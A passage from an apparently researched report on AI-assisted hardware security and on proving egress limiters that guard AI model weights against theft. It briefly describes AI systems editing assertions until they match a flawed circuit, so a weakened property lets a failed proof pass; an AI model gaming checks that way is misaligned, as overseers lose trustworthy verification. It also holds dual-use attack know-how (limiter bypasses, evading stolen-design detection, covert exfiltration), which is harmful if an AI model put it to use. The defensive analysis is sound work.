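| Collini and colleagues | GPT-5 | 12 blocks of a security chip, with 39 planted bugs | 19 of 39 | 18 of 51 reports |
| Hasan and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 modules with one flaw each | The six strongest models averaged 50% alone and 90% with the list | Not reported |
| Santana and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot | 32 small modules, 5 of them clean | 24 of the 27 flawed modules passed the full process | All 5 clean modules |

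The chip in the MARVEL experiment was a modified version of OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. Besides the 19 real bugs and 18 false alarms, the agents raised 14 warnings about conditions that were relevant to security but not exploitable. Their success varied between blocks. They found all three bugs in the block that controls the chip's life cycle, but only one of ten in the controller for its one-time-programmable memory. Half of the false alarms came from three blocks that had no planted bugs.

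The search cost about $3 and took about half an hour per block. Collini and colleagues assume that an engineer needs 20 minutes to check each report, so checking all 51 would take about 17 hours. For a company about to manufacture a chip, the search is well worth the money and time, even though the agents missed half of the bugs.

The SecureRAG-RTL experiment used only 14 modules, so each flaw moves a model's score by seven percentage points. GPT-5 found 8 flaws without the list and 12 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 7 to all 14. Some of the gain may come from the list suggesting what kind of flaw to look for. Hasan and colleagues don't report how often the same hints led models to flag sound code as flawed. Such false alarms would matter much more in a chip with hundreds of modules.

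The 84% success rate that Santana and colleagues report is the share of all 32 modules that eventually passed the tests, after up to three rounds of repair, not a detection rate. Copilot wrote those tests itself, and many didn't check the security property they were supposed to. Three of the five clean modules also count as successes, although Copilot had wrongly reported flaws in them. Five clean modules is a small sample, but if the true false-alarm rate were 50%, Copilot would flag all five only about 3% of the time.

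Planted bugs have another weakness as a test, because contest organisers usually start from a public design and a model may find the bugs by comparing the two versions. Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AttackonCTF*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 contest chips based on OpenTitan, with 50 planted bugs in total. The models could see the original design, or a list of the differences from it, and found up to 83% of the bugs. Rostami and colleagues then rewrote the code without changing what it did, by renaming signals and adding harmless differences. Rewriting 10% of the code halved the models' accuracy, and rewriting all of it cut accuracy by 78.6%, apparently because the models had relied on the comparison.

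The MARVEL agents did not have the original, although OpenTitan's public code may have been in GPT-5's training data. Comparison is a good method when a trustworthy original exists. If a supplier sells a modified version of an open design, a model that explains every difference could help find a hardware Trojan. Comparison can't help with a new design, such as a developer's own byte counter.

Most of these experiments also used models well behind the best of late 2026. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (August 2026) still used GPT-4o as its baseline. Low scores from such models are weak evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do now.

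### Unknown bugs in a real security chip

In November 2026, *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had found five previously unknown bugs in OpenTitan's RTL. The AI scanned the top level of the Earl Grey chip, which connects the chip's blocks and includes parts such as the flash memory controller. The scan covered 100 files and 23,500 lines and cost $146 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all five of the scan's findings.

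The system starts with a description, at most 90 lines long, of what the chip must protect and whom it should distrust. One agent studies the project and answers the others' questions. Separate agents then read one file each and report possible bugs, and another agent merges duplicates. A sceptical reviewer rejects any finding that the code doesn't support. For each remaining finding, an agent writes a test that triggers the bug in a simulator, and a final review rejects tests that altered the design to make the bug appear. All five RTL bugs passed this check.

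The description matters because security chips contain code that looks wrong to an outsider. OpenTitan's startup firmware, for example, stores "true" and "false" as 11100111001 and 00111010100 instead of 1 and 0. The two patterns differ in eight places, so an attacker who flips one bit with a laser can't turn one into the other. A model without this information may report the odd values as a mistake, or miss a place where an engineer used an ordinary 1 and 0.

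MacDonald and colleagues also compared results with and without the description, using the main firmware of Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. With the description, Caliptra's maintainers accepted all 24 findings from three scans, after the researchers settled some disagreements between them. Without it, 5 of 21 findings were false alarms.

Only five of the 64 confirmed bugs were in RTL, and the rest were in firmware. The total counts some bugs more than once, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware. A "security-relevant" bug here can be a missing safeguard that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the bugs, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious they are or whether they affect the OpenTitan chips already in Chromebooks.

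Even so, five bugs in 23,500 lines is about 0.2 per 1,000 lines, in a project that exists to produce secure chips. A 3,000-line limiter with the same density would have about a 47% chance of containing at least one such bug. Scanning it would cost about $19 at the same rate, so its owner has no good reason to skip the scan.

One scan is not enough, however. In five scans of the Caliptra firmware, the system reported 25 different issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists use a formula for counting unseen species that also works here. If $m$ is the number of scans, $Q_1$ the number of issues seen once and $Q_2$ the number seen twice, the number still unseen is at least roughly

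$$\frac{m-1}{m} \cdot \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = \frac{4}{5} \cdot \frac{16^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 20.$$

Further scans with the same model would probably have flagged about 20 more issues, though some might have been false alarms.

Stronger models also find more bugs. Of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware, all fixed after the models' training data ended, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10 and the newer Gemini 4 Argon found 17. Flash had spotted 18, but its own reviewers wrongly dismissed eight. Nobody ran Argon on the OpenTitan RTL, so AI could probably have found more than five bugs there at the time.

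### Why had nobody reported such flaws before?

In mid-2026, Andreas Kuehlmann of Arteris wrote that AI models had found no notable vulnerabilities in hardware, by which Kuehlmann meant chips. The known findings were all in software, and Kuehlmann noted that none were in UEFI firmware. Google and Anthropic have since announced the EDK II flaw, which is in UEFI firmware. Kuehlmann expected AI to find chip vulnerabilities soon, but gave three reasons why it had not yet done so.

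One reason was that hardware security is a young field. Programmers have been defending software since the Morris worm of 1988, while hardware became a recognised concern only around 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors. This reason still partly holds, because an AI search works much better on a project with a written list of threats and a good set of tests. OpenTitan and Caliptra have both, but many commercial designs probably don't. However, writing 90 lines of description is a small job for anyone who knows the chip.

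Models also have few chip designs to learn from, though this has mattered less than it might seem. GitHub has 395 million public repositories, while OpenCores, an archive of open hardware, has fewer than 900 designs. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash found the OpenTitan bugs without any special training on hardware, and the models that Hasan and colleagues tested improved greatly when given a few pages about known weaknesses. A model can apparently make up for much of what it didn't learn in training by reading about hardware during the search.

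Kuehlmann's remaining reason was that companies use open hardware mostly for research, so a bug in an open design doesn't spread to thousands of products as a bug in open software does. But how widely a design is used affects how much damage a flaw does, not whether a model can find it. Some open designs are also used outside research, including OpenTitan in Chromebooks and Caliptra in production data-centre chips. These are still exceptions, but attestation depends on components of this kind. Proprietary designs can spread flaws just as widely, as the shared loader in Xilinx's 7-series chips did with Starbleed.

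The five OpenTitan bugs therefore make part of Kuehlmann's general claim out of date. There seems to be no public report of AI discovering a flaw in the silicon of a commercial processor, or a new side channel, which is a way to infer secrets from effects such as timing. People are still finding such flaws. In August 2026, MIT researchers exploited the brief moment after a processor clears its prediction records and before it next uses them. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, they used this attack to obtain a Linux system's password file.

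The public record may also lag behind what companies know. If a chip maker finds a bug in its own RTL before manufacture, it fixes the bug and has no reason to tell anyone. Intel, for example, has access to Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders would probably not see most of what Intel finds with it.

### Kernel bugs on Apple's M5

In 2026, attackers used Claude Mythos Preview to find bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, on computers with Apple's M5 processor. They then got past one of the processor's hardware defences. The attack did not reveal a flaw in the chip, although it can easily look like an example of AI finding one.

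Many processors now include circuits that make software bugs harder to exploit, for example by blocking programs from misusing memory. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) describes this protection as one of three foundational security capabilities in the company's chips. Even when such a circuit works as intended, an attacker may find a route through the software that it was not designed to block.

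Apple can fix the kernel bugs with a software update, without changing the chip. The M5 case is evidence that AI helps attackers get through a layered defence, but not that it can find flaws in processors.

### Security requirements that nobody wrote down

AI also writes RTL, and it tends to leave out protections that the instructions don't mention. In *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write 98 blocks from real chip designs, each in four hardware languages. The instructions described what each block should do but not how it should protect its data. The models passed 73% to 79% of the functional tests but only 14% to 35% of the security tests. MiniMax-M3, which did best on the functional tests, passed 20% of the security tests.

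A typical omission is failing to erase a buffer that holds a secret key. A safe design erases the buffer after use and whenever an operation fails or is cancelled. An encryption circuit that never erases the buffer still produces the right output, so an ordinary test can't reveal the problem.

Instructions that leave out security are a fair test of the models because engineers often leave it out too. Yang and colleagues looked at 28 OpenTitan blocks that list their security countermeasures and found all 283 in configuration files separate from the description of what the block does. An engineer who pasted only that description into a chatbot could therefore leave out every countermeasure without noticing.

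Naming the relevant type of weakness raised the models' pass rate on the security tests to 56–64%, but their functional scores fell to about the same range. The share of designs that passed both kinds of test rose from 8–32% to 47–54%. Yang and colleagues then built a system that works out the missing requirements before the model writes the code, which raised that share to 62%. They ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, so current models may do better in normal use.

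An instruction to "let out at most 100 kilobytes per second" similarly omits that the allowance should start empty after a restart, that packet headers count toward the limit, and that the counter must not wrap around to zero. A model could write a limiter that meets the instruction in every test and still gets all three wrong.

Copilot made the opposite mistake when it raised false alarms, often criticising clean modules for lacking locks or access controls that they didn't need. In both cases, the model had to guess what the designer wanted. Writing down what the designer wants as rules would help a model produce the design and then search it for flaws. AI can also help prove that a design follows such rules.

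### Working backwards from gates and chips

An attacker who can't get the RTL may still be able to reconstruct part of it. Someone who photographs every layer of a chip can trace the gates and wires to obtain a netlist, but the netlist has no comments and few useful names. The slow part is working out which of a million gates form a counter or check a password.

AI models can already do some narrower tasks with netlists, according to the review by Knechtel and colleagues. GLLaMoR turns a netlist into a list of connections and has a model trace paths through it to find the most important gates. NetlistWhisperer predicts which wires would leak secrets through the chip's power use. NetDeTox rewrites small parts of a circuit so that software for detecting stolen designs no longer recognises it, and succeeded in 90% of tests. These systems can't explain an unknown commercial chip, but they remove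 some of the manual work.

Similar tools could help analyze a bitstream once someone has decrypted the file and worked out its format. Kataria and colleagues avoided most of that work on the Cisco router by changing only the settings for the FPGA's pins. With good tools for reading bitstreams, an attacker could find the byte counter itself and make a subtler change, such as letting data out uncounted only when a packet contains a certain pattern.

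The remaining option is to study a finished chip from outside. In *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did this to processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agents investigated conditions that matter for Spectre attacks, which exploit the way many processors predict which instructions they will need next and run them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but may leave traces in its cache, from which an attacker can infer secrets. Whether this works depends on details that manufacturers often don't publish.

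The agents designed experiments, wrote small programs, ran them on the chip and interpreted the timings. One of the 26 questions was how many return addresses the processor stores to predict where functions will return. For the XuanTie C910, the answer is 12. In early tests, the agent that interpreted the results tended to accept a plausible explanation without ruling out others. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the agents record the result they would expect under each explanation before running an experiment.

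On the C910, the agents were right in 65 of 80 attempts using GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The processor's design is public, so the model might have remembered some answers. Lyu and colleagues also tested the agents on a simulated processor whose settings had been changed and kept hidden. There they were right in 83 of 100 attempts, and memory is less likely to explain those results. The agents answered every question correctly at least once in five tries, but an attacker facing an unknown chip would not know which try was correct.

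These experiments measured how processors behave and did not uncover a new type of attack, but they help an attacker decide which known attacks might work on a chip. That previously took an expert a lot of time for each processor model. This mainly threatens attestation and trusted execution environments, because an attacker can rent or buy the same processor and run programs on it. The threat is smaller for a limiter that only counts bytes, because an intruder can't run programs on it.

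### Does keeping a design secret still protect it?

Secrecy still slows down outsiders, since AI does best when it has the RTL, and most commercial RTL is private. But cheap AI search makes stolen RTL more valuable. A thief used to need a team of specialists to look for flaws in a copied chip design, and can now start with a model and a few hundred dollars. A state with the budget assumed in the Security Level 5 draft could probably steal a supplier's source code, so a limiter should remain safe even if the attacker has all of it.

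Designs can also leak through AI models. Some chip companies train models on their own RTL to help their engineers. Knechtel and colleagues describe a study called VeriLeaky, in which models trained this way reproduced complete cryptographic circuits from the private code. Giving a model just the list of a circuit's inputs and outputs made the leaks worse. Anyone who can use such a model, including a contractor or an intruder, might be able to extract the design without access to the company's code repository.

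Secrecy also limits what the buyer can check. MacDonald and colleagues could find the OpenTitan bugs because the design is open. Someone who builds a limiter on a commercial FPGA can't run the same search on the chip's boot ROM or loader, where most of the published attacks on such chips succeeded. The buyer has to rely on the maker to search those parts, but could at least ask which AI models it used and how many times it ran them.

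An open design gives attackers the same access as defenders, so whether openness improves security depends largely on when flaws are found. Before manufacture, the designers can fix whatever AI finds. Three open projects already use the MJOLNIR system to check proposed changes, and it checked more than 800 in four months. After manufacture, the silicon stays the same while AI models improve. A chip that passed every search in 2026 may still be in use in 2031, when an attacker could search the same RTL with a much better model.

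A limiter's owner can search the byte counter for flaws again whenever a stronger model comes out, and load a corrected bitstream if the search finds one. The owner can't fix the FPGA's fixed circuits this way, whether their design is open or secret. It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually find a flaw in those circuits, and to prevent the servers from accessing the chip's ports and memory.

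## Can a small protective device be proved correct?

An AI model that searches a byte counter for flaws and finds none may still have missed one. Because the circuit is so small, engineers can also formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that its design obeys a stated rule for every possible input.

An engineer writes the rule in a form that a computer can interpret, usually SystemVerilog Assertions for chips, which describe how signals may change over time. A tool then converts the RTL into a mathematical model that gives the circuit's next state for every combination of current state and input. A solver program searches the model for a case that breaks the rule and prints any it finds as a counterexample. If the solver can show that no such case exists, it has proved the rule for that model.

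Testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. A limiter with a 64-bit budget and packets of up to 1,500 bytes has more than $10^{22}$ combinations of budget and packet length. A solver can rule out huge groups of these at once, such as every case in which the packet is longer than the budget. This gets much harder in large designs, which have vastly more possible states. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated testing is still the main way of checking chips.

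### Proving the cap

Suppose the limiter is a token bucket that refills at a rate $r$ up to a maximum $B$, and passes a packet only if the remaining budget covers the packet's length. The proof must show that at most $B + rT$ bytes can leave in any period of length $T$.

The proof works by induction: a statement is true at the start, and if it is true at one tick of the clock, it is also true at the next. Let $b_0$ be the budget when the period starts, $b_T$ the budget after $T$ ticks, and $S_T$ the number of bytes that have left in between. If $r$ is the refill per tick, the statement is

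$$S_T + b_T \le b_0 + rT.$$

At the start no bytes have left, so both sides equal $b_0$. In each tick, the refill adds at most $r$ to the budget, and less if the bucket is nearly full. Passing a packet takes its length out of the budget and adds the same number to the bytes that have left, so the sum on the left stays the same. The left side therefore grows by at most $r$ per tick while the right side grows by exactly $r$, and the statement remains true. Since the budget never goes below zero or above $B$,

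$$S_T \le b_0 + rT \le B + rT.$$

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the same bound for a bucket that starts full. With a refill of 100 kB/s and a 10 MB bucket, at most 8.65 GB can leave in a day. Stealing a 2 TB file would take 231 days, and starting with a full bucket shortens that by only 100 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues want egress limits to provide "deterministic throughput caps", and this bound is a precise version of that requirement.

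The proof is practical because the solver has to check only one tick, however long the period is. The engineer adds a counter to the model, but not to the real circuit, to total the bytes that leave.

A failed proof can also expose a design flaw. Suppose the circuit uses the length stated in a packet's header to decide whether the packet may pass, but subtracts the number of bytes that actually leave. With 100 bytes of budget left, a 1,500-byte packet with a stated length of 64 bytes would pass. The subtraction gives −1,400, which a 32-bit register stores as 4,294,965,896. The next refill trims this to the 10 MB maximum, so the bucket is full again, and a thief can repeat this indefinitely. Engineers who test with well-formed packets would miss this flaw, but a solver would find it because it also checks packets with false lengths in their headers.

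### What the proof assumes

The proof measures time in clock ticks, so it relies on the clock. Doubling the clock's speed doubles the cap. The clock should therefore be a crystal inside the device, not a time signal that the servers can influence.

A reset breaks the induction if the bucket restarts full, because the budget increases without any time passing. If the bucket restarts empty, a reset can only reduce the left side of the inequality, so the bound still holds.

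Ordinary network equipment often does the opposite. The internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997) requires traffic-smoothing devices to start with a full bucket. By default, they also forward packets that exceed the allowance as ordinary traffic instead of dropping them. An engineer who reused such a circuit in a limiter could prove that it met the standard even though it enforced no cap.

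The circuit also has to count every byte on the wire. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) leaves out the link-layer header, which is 14 bytes for Ethernet, because that header changes along a packet's route. It limits the resulting error by counting every packet as at least some minimum size. With a minimum of 64 bytes, the uncounted headers would let traffic exceed the cap by at most 22%.

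Even a limiter that counts bytes perfectly does not capture all the information that leaves, because a thief can also encode data in the timing of packets. At 100 kB/s, the limiter passes about 1,560 packets per second if each is 64 bytes. If the thief can time each packet to the microsecond and an accomplice can measure the gaps, the timing adds only about 2 kB/s, or 2%.

The proof covers only the device as the engineer modelled it, so it can't rule out a cable that bypasses the limiter but was left out of the model. If a management port can change $r$, the model has to include the port and a rule about who may use it.

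### Hardware security modules

Researchers have proved that working devices obey rules more demanding than a byte cap. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) verifies three hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret and answer a few commands without revealing it. The proofs assume that an intruder controls the computer connected to the module and can set every input wire and read every output wire at each clock cycle. An intruder on the servers behind a limiter has at most the same power over the limiter's data port.

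The rule, called information-preserving refinement, had to cover secrets that leak through timing, so it compares the real device with an imaginary one in which a program called an emulator produces the signals on the wires. The emulator can send commands to the specification but can't see the secret. If no intruder can tell the two devices apart, the real one reveals nothing beyond what its specification allows.

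For example, a PIN check that stops at the first wrong digit takes longer when more of the leading digits are right. An emulator without access to the PIN can't reproduce those delays, so the proof fails.

| Device | Core of the specification | Circuit | Program | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup protected by a PIN | 32 lines | 2,670 lines | 190 lines | 470 lines | 217 minutes |
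| Password hasher | 5 lines | 3,020 lines | 240 lines | 650 lines | 78 minutes |
| One-time code generator | 10 lines | 2,950 lines | 360 lines | 830 lines | 52 minutes |

These devices are about the size of the 3,000-line limiter assumed earlier. Verification caught mistakes in both their circuits and their programs. In the password hasher, one part of the circuit could receive an unintended command just after a reset, but only if some uninitialised wires happened to hold a particular value. Athalye and colleagues note that this would have been hard to find by testing.

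Another bug resembled the reset failure in a limiter. The PIN device allowed ten wrong guesses, and a correct guess cleared the count. But it saved a cleared count slightly sooner than an increased one. An intruder could cut the power between those two moments, before a wrong guess was counted, and so try every possible PIN. The program gave the right answers and recovered properly from power cuts, so ordinary tests might well have missed the bug. The researchers fixed it by making the device take the same time to save either result.

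These devices were simple, and none could create the public-key signatures that commercial security modules often provide. In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) extended the method to a device that signs certificates, using the Ibex processor from OpenTitan. The framework, Parfait (also presented at a conference by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024), connects a 40-line specification to 13,500 lines of circuit code and 2,300 lines of software.

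Checking the Ibex version took 80 hours of computing. Once the framework existed, switching to a different processor took only two hours of work and 10 lines of new proof. The verified device made only 1.1 signatures a second, while two commercial ones made 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the gap came from the compiler the proof depended on, which produces slower code than ordinary compilers.

A developer can't apply Parfait to a limiter as it stands. Athalye leaves rate limiting with a real-time clock to future work, along with circuits that have several clocks, which are common in network equipment. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to devices that generate random numbers, which a limiter doesn't need. A basic limiter also holds no secret and only has to enforce the byte cap, a simpler kind of rule that standard tools can check.

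Makers of open security chips combine proofs with tests and checklists. OpenTitan's engineers check each block's list of security countermeasures before approving the block. Yang and colleagues found no such lists in three other open hardware projects. OpenTitan's process still missed the five bugs that AI found in its RTL.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Athalye acknowledges that Parfait can't stop attacks that exploit a mistake in the specification. The same is true of any proof. A rule can also hold for a trivial reason. Suppose the rule is that nobody can change the cap after staff have locked it. If a wiring mistake prevents the lock from ever engaging, the solver reports that the rule holds because the cap is never locked, even though anyone can change it. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) tries to detect such cases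 automatically.

A proof also depends on the tools used to produce it. For Parfait, Athalye's list of these tools includes three proof systems, a solver, two compilers and the software that turns the circuit into a model. For a limiter on an FPGA, it would also include the vendor's program that translates RTL into a bitstream. Engineers can use a separate tool to check that the netlist, an intermediate output, does the same thing as the RTL. The step from netlist to bitstream is harder to check where the maker, like Xilinx, does not publish the full bitstream format. The proof also gives no assurance if an attacker can load a different bitstream.

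Fault injection breaks the assumption that a register keeps its value until the circuit changes it. A laser pulse that flipped the top bit of the budget would greatly increase it, but the next refill would reduce it to $B$. The thief would therefore gain at most about one full bucket, or 10 MB, from each successful pulse. A flipped bit in the register that holds $r$ could raise the cap until somebody noticed, so a cautious designer would fix $r$ in the circuit or store several copies of it.

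Athalye's model includes timing but not power use, temperature or radio emissions, which matter much more for a device that holds a key than for one that counts bytes. The proof also covers only the design, not the manufactured chip, so it can't reveal a hardware Trojan added at the factory.

### AI-written rules and proofs

Writing assertions takes expertise that few engineers have. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, write them using 192 chip designs and descriptions in ordinary English. A commercial tool could prove 43.2% of the assertions when the model worked from only the description and the RTL, and 82.0% when the model could look up parts of the design, query the tool and correct its work over up to three rounds.

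The model fixed 59.3% of syntax failures, but it fully recovered in only 20 of the 101 cases where the tool had disproved an assertion. In such cases either the assertion or the circuit is wrong, but the system edits the assertion until it matches the circuit's behavior. If a limiter had a real flaw, these edits could turn a correct assertion into one that permits the flaw. The 82.0% therefore measures how often assertions agree with circuits, not how often they express what the designer wanted.

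Zheng and colleagues describe the same risk in other systems that write assertions from finished RTL. Writing the assertions before the RTL exists makes them more independent, but the model then has to guess details such as signal names and timing. Some researchers plant faults in the circuit and check whether the assertions catch them. For a limiter, an engineer could remove the budget check or start the bucket full, and reject any set of assertions that still passed.

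*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a system that uses formal properties to settle ambiguities before a model writes any code. When a proof fails, the system uses the failure to revise the RTL, the specification and the properties together. This could catch an instruction that leaves unclear whether headers count toward the cap. But a person should approve every change to the properties, because weakening a property may be the easiest way to make a failed proof pass.

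Letting AI write the proof itself is safer, because a separate program can check each step. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates RTL into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An AI model suggests intermediate results, and Lean's error messages help it correct the ones that fail. A bad suggestion wastes time, but the checker won't accept a proof of a false statement unless the checker itself has a bug.

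Results from software suggest that strong models can already do much of this work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs about system software written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 87% of the 460 tasks whose original proofs needed intermediate results. Without a system built to help them, GPT-5 completed 50% of the whole benchmark and the older o4-mini completed 17%. These models are about a year old, so current ones would probably do better. There seems to be no comparable public test of the best models on hardware proofs.

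AI models' scores on hardware benchmarks can be misleading because the models may have seen the answers in training. Knechtel and colleagues describe a study that found nearly 100% contamination of standard tests, including VerilogEval, in most commercial models. Contamination matters less to a developer proving its own limiter correct, because the checker's result does not depend on whether the model worked out its answer or recalled it.

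### Whom do cheaper proofs help?

AI search helps both attackers and defenders, but a proof mainly helps the defender. Once an engineer has proved that the device enforces the cap, no AI model an attacker runs on the RTL will find an input that breaks the cap, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Search alone can't guarantee this, because even repeated scans can miss flaws. The defender can also discard many failed proof attempts and keep the one that passes the checker.

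This argument is strong for the byte counter, but it depends on the owner being able to write down everything the device should do. That is feasible for a circuit that only counts bytes and drops packets. Adding remote monitoring, user accounts and automatic updates makes it much harder, because each feature needs its own rules, and the rules for how features interact are the easiest to forget.

An attacker can also use AI to look for ways to violate the proof's assumptions. If the proof assumes that the clock runs at the stated speed, for example, a model can search for a command that changes the clock. The assumptions are a smaller target than the whole device, and defenders can run the same search first. But the owner usually can't check the vendor's boot ROM and loader this way.

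The vendors could prove rules about those parts themselves. One such rule, that no command takes effect before the authentication check succeeds, is short and easy to write as an assertion. A solver given this rule and the RTL of the 7-series loader would probably have found the Starbleed flaw before Xilinx made the first chip. A buyer could therefore ask a vendor which rules it has proved for its loader, and read them as well as the results.

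## How much does a protection that may be flawed still reduce the risk of theft?

An egress limiter can make theft of a model's weights less likely even if nobody is sure that it works, because an attacker who controls the servers holding the model also needs a usable flaw in the limiter and a way to reach it. Without a limiter, controlling the servers is enough to steal the weights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder has a 20% chance of taking over the servers in a given year, and then a 10% chance of finding and reaching a usable flaw in the limiter. The risk of losing the weights this way falls from 20% to 2%. Even a much worse limiter, for which that second chance is 50%, would halve the risk.

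Some security specialists object to such calculations because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the owner still can't be sure when an attack will come or whether it will succeed. They accept that past data are almost useless for predicting one-off attacks by hostile governments. For such attacks, a figure like 10% expresses only how strongly someone believes the device has a usable flaw, and informed people could disagree widely. The earlier estimates for a 3,000-line limiter ranged from 3% to 63%. The figures are mainly useful for comparing designs, since one design can be better than another over a wide range of guesses.

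### When a limiter adds a way in

A limiter also adds a device to the network, and an attacker may get in through it, as attackers did through Cisco's firewalls in 2025.

Let $a$ be the chance that an intruder takes over the servers without using the limiter, $f$ the chance that the intruder then gets past it, and $b$ the chance that an intruder gets in through the limiter. Someone who gets in that way already controls the device, so it no longer protects the weights. The risk of theft is then roughly

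$$R = af + b,$$

compared with $a$ if there is no limiter. The limiter helps only if $b$ is less than $a(1-f)$.

With $a$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, the limiter would do more harm than good only if $b$ exceeded 18%, so even a carelessly built one would probably help. But in a weight enclave where $a$ is only 1%, the limiter would have no net benefit if $b$ were 0.9%. A new way in therefore matters most on the best-protected networks, whose owners are also the most likely to install limiters.

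A limiter with no management port and no update connection keeps $b$ close to zero. A management port on the office network could make $b$ much higher, because the limiter would then link the office to the servers.

Sharing an update system between the servers and the limiter raises $f$. Suppose 30% of successful intruders take over the servers through a system that also signs and installs the limiter's updates. Those intruders also get past the limiter. If the others still have a 10% chance of getting past it, $f$ becomes 37%, and the risk of theft is 7.4% instead of 2%. Shared code, such as common server firmware, has a similar effect. The limiter should therefore have its own code, signing key and administrators.

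### Two devices in a row

A developer can also put two limiters on the same line, so that data has to pass through both. The stricter device sets the speed, so one sound limiter is enough. But the line goes down if either device breaks.

With limiters on parallel lines, however, a thief needs only one bad line. If ten lines had ten different designs with unrelated flaws, and each design had a 10% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that at least one line could leak would be 65%, compared with 10% if all ten shared one design. A developer should therefore combine different designs within each line and repeat the same arrangement on every line.

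Thiergart and colleagues require each network link between facilities to have two encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers, which they describe as the NSA's "Rule of Two". They cite an NSA programme that lets US agencies protect classified data with commercial products. The programme's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes designs with two nested, independent encryption tunnels, so someone who breaks the outer one finds only more encrypted data. According to NSA guidance, an attacker should never be able to break both tunnels by exploiting a single cryptographic implementation.

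The programme originally required two vendors, but Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* reports that the rules now permit some designs in which one manufacturer makes both layers. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter, but they apply the rule only to encryptors, not to the bandwidth limit around a weight enclave. They also doubt that even several encryptors in series could protect a long-distance link against a state. According to the NIST guidance that their standard builds on, mixing technologies adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

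The rule also relies on different suppliers making different mistakes.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of this. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students' programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, about the scale of a simple limiter.

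Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran them on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases.

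Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one student tested only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought such faults came from the difficulty of the problem, since the specification was clear.

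For security, whether any failures are shared matters more than how many are, because an attacker can look for one bad input and send it every time. Knight and Leveson's results include 90 pairs of imperfect programs, with one program from each university. In 36 of these pairs, at least one of the million inputs made both programs fail, whether through a shared mistake or by chance.

Supporters of using several program versions criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper warned that the result might not extend to other programs. It also said that using several versions could still be useful, even if it helped less than the theory predicted.

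AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running models from several companies, and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Switching to a different agent system did not help much. Of the 158 pairs of imperfect programs written by different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to find the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

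Ron and colleagues still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 by combining the programs in groups of three and taking the majority answer. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, so much of this gain came from outvoting it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the prompt.

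### The effect of shared causes

The benefit of a second limiter can be estimated with more invented numbers. Suppose each of two limiters on a line has a 10% chance of a usable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 1%. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each device's chance $p$ comes from causes that affect both. The chance that both have a usable flaw is then roughly

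$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

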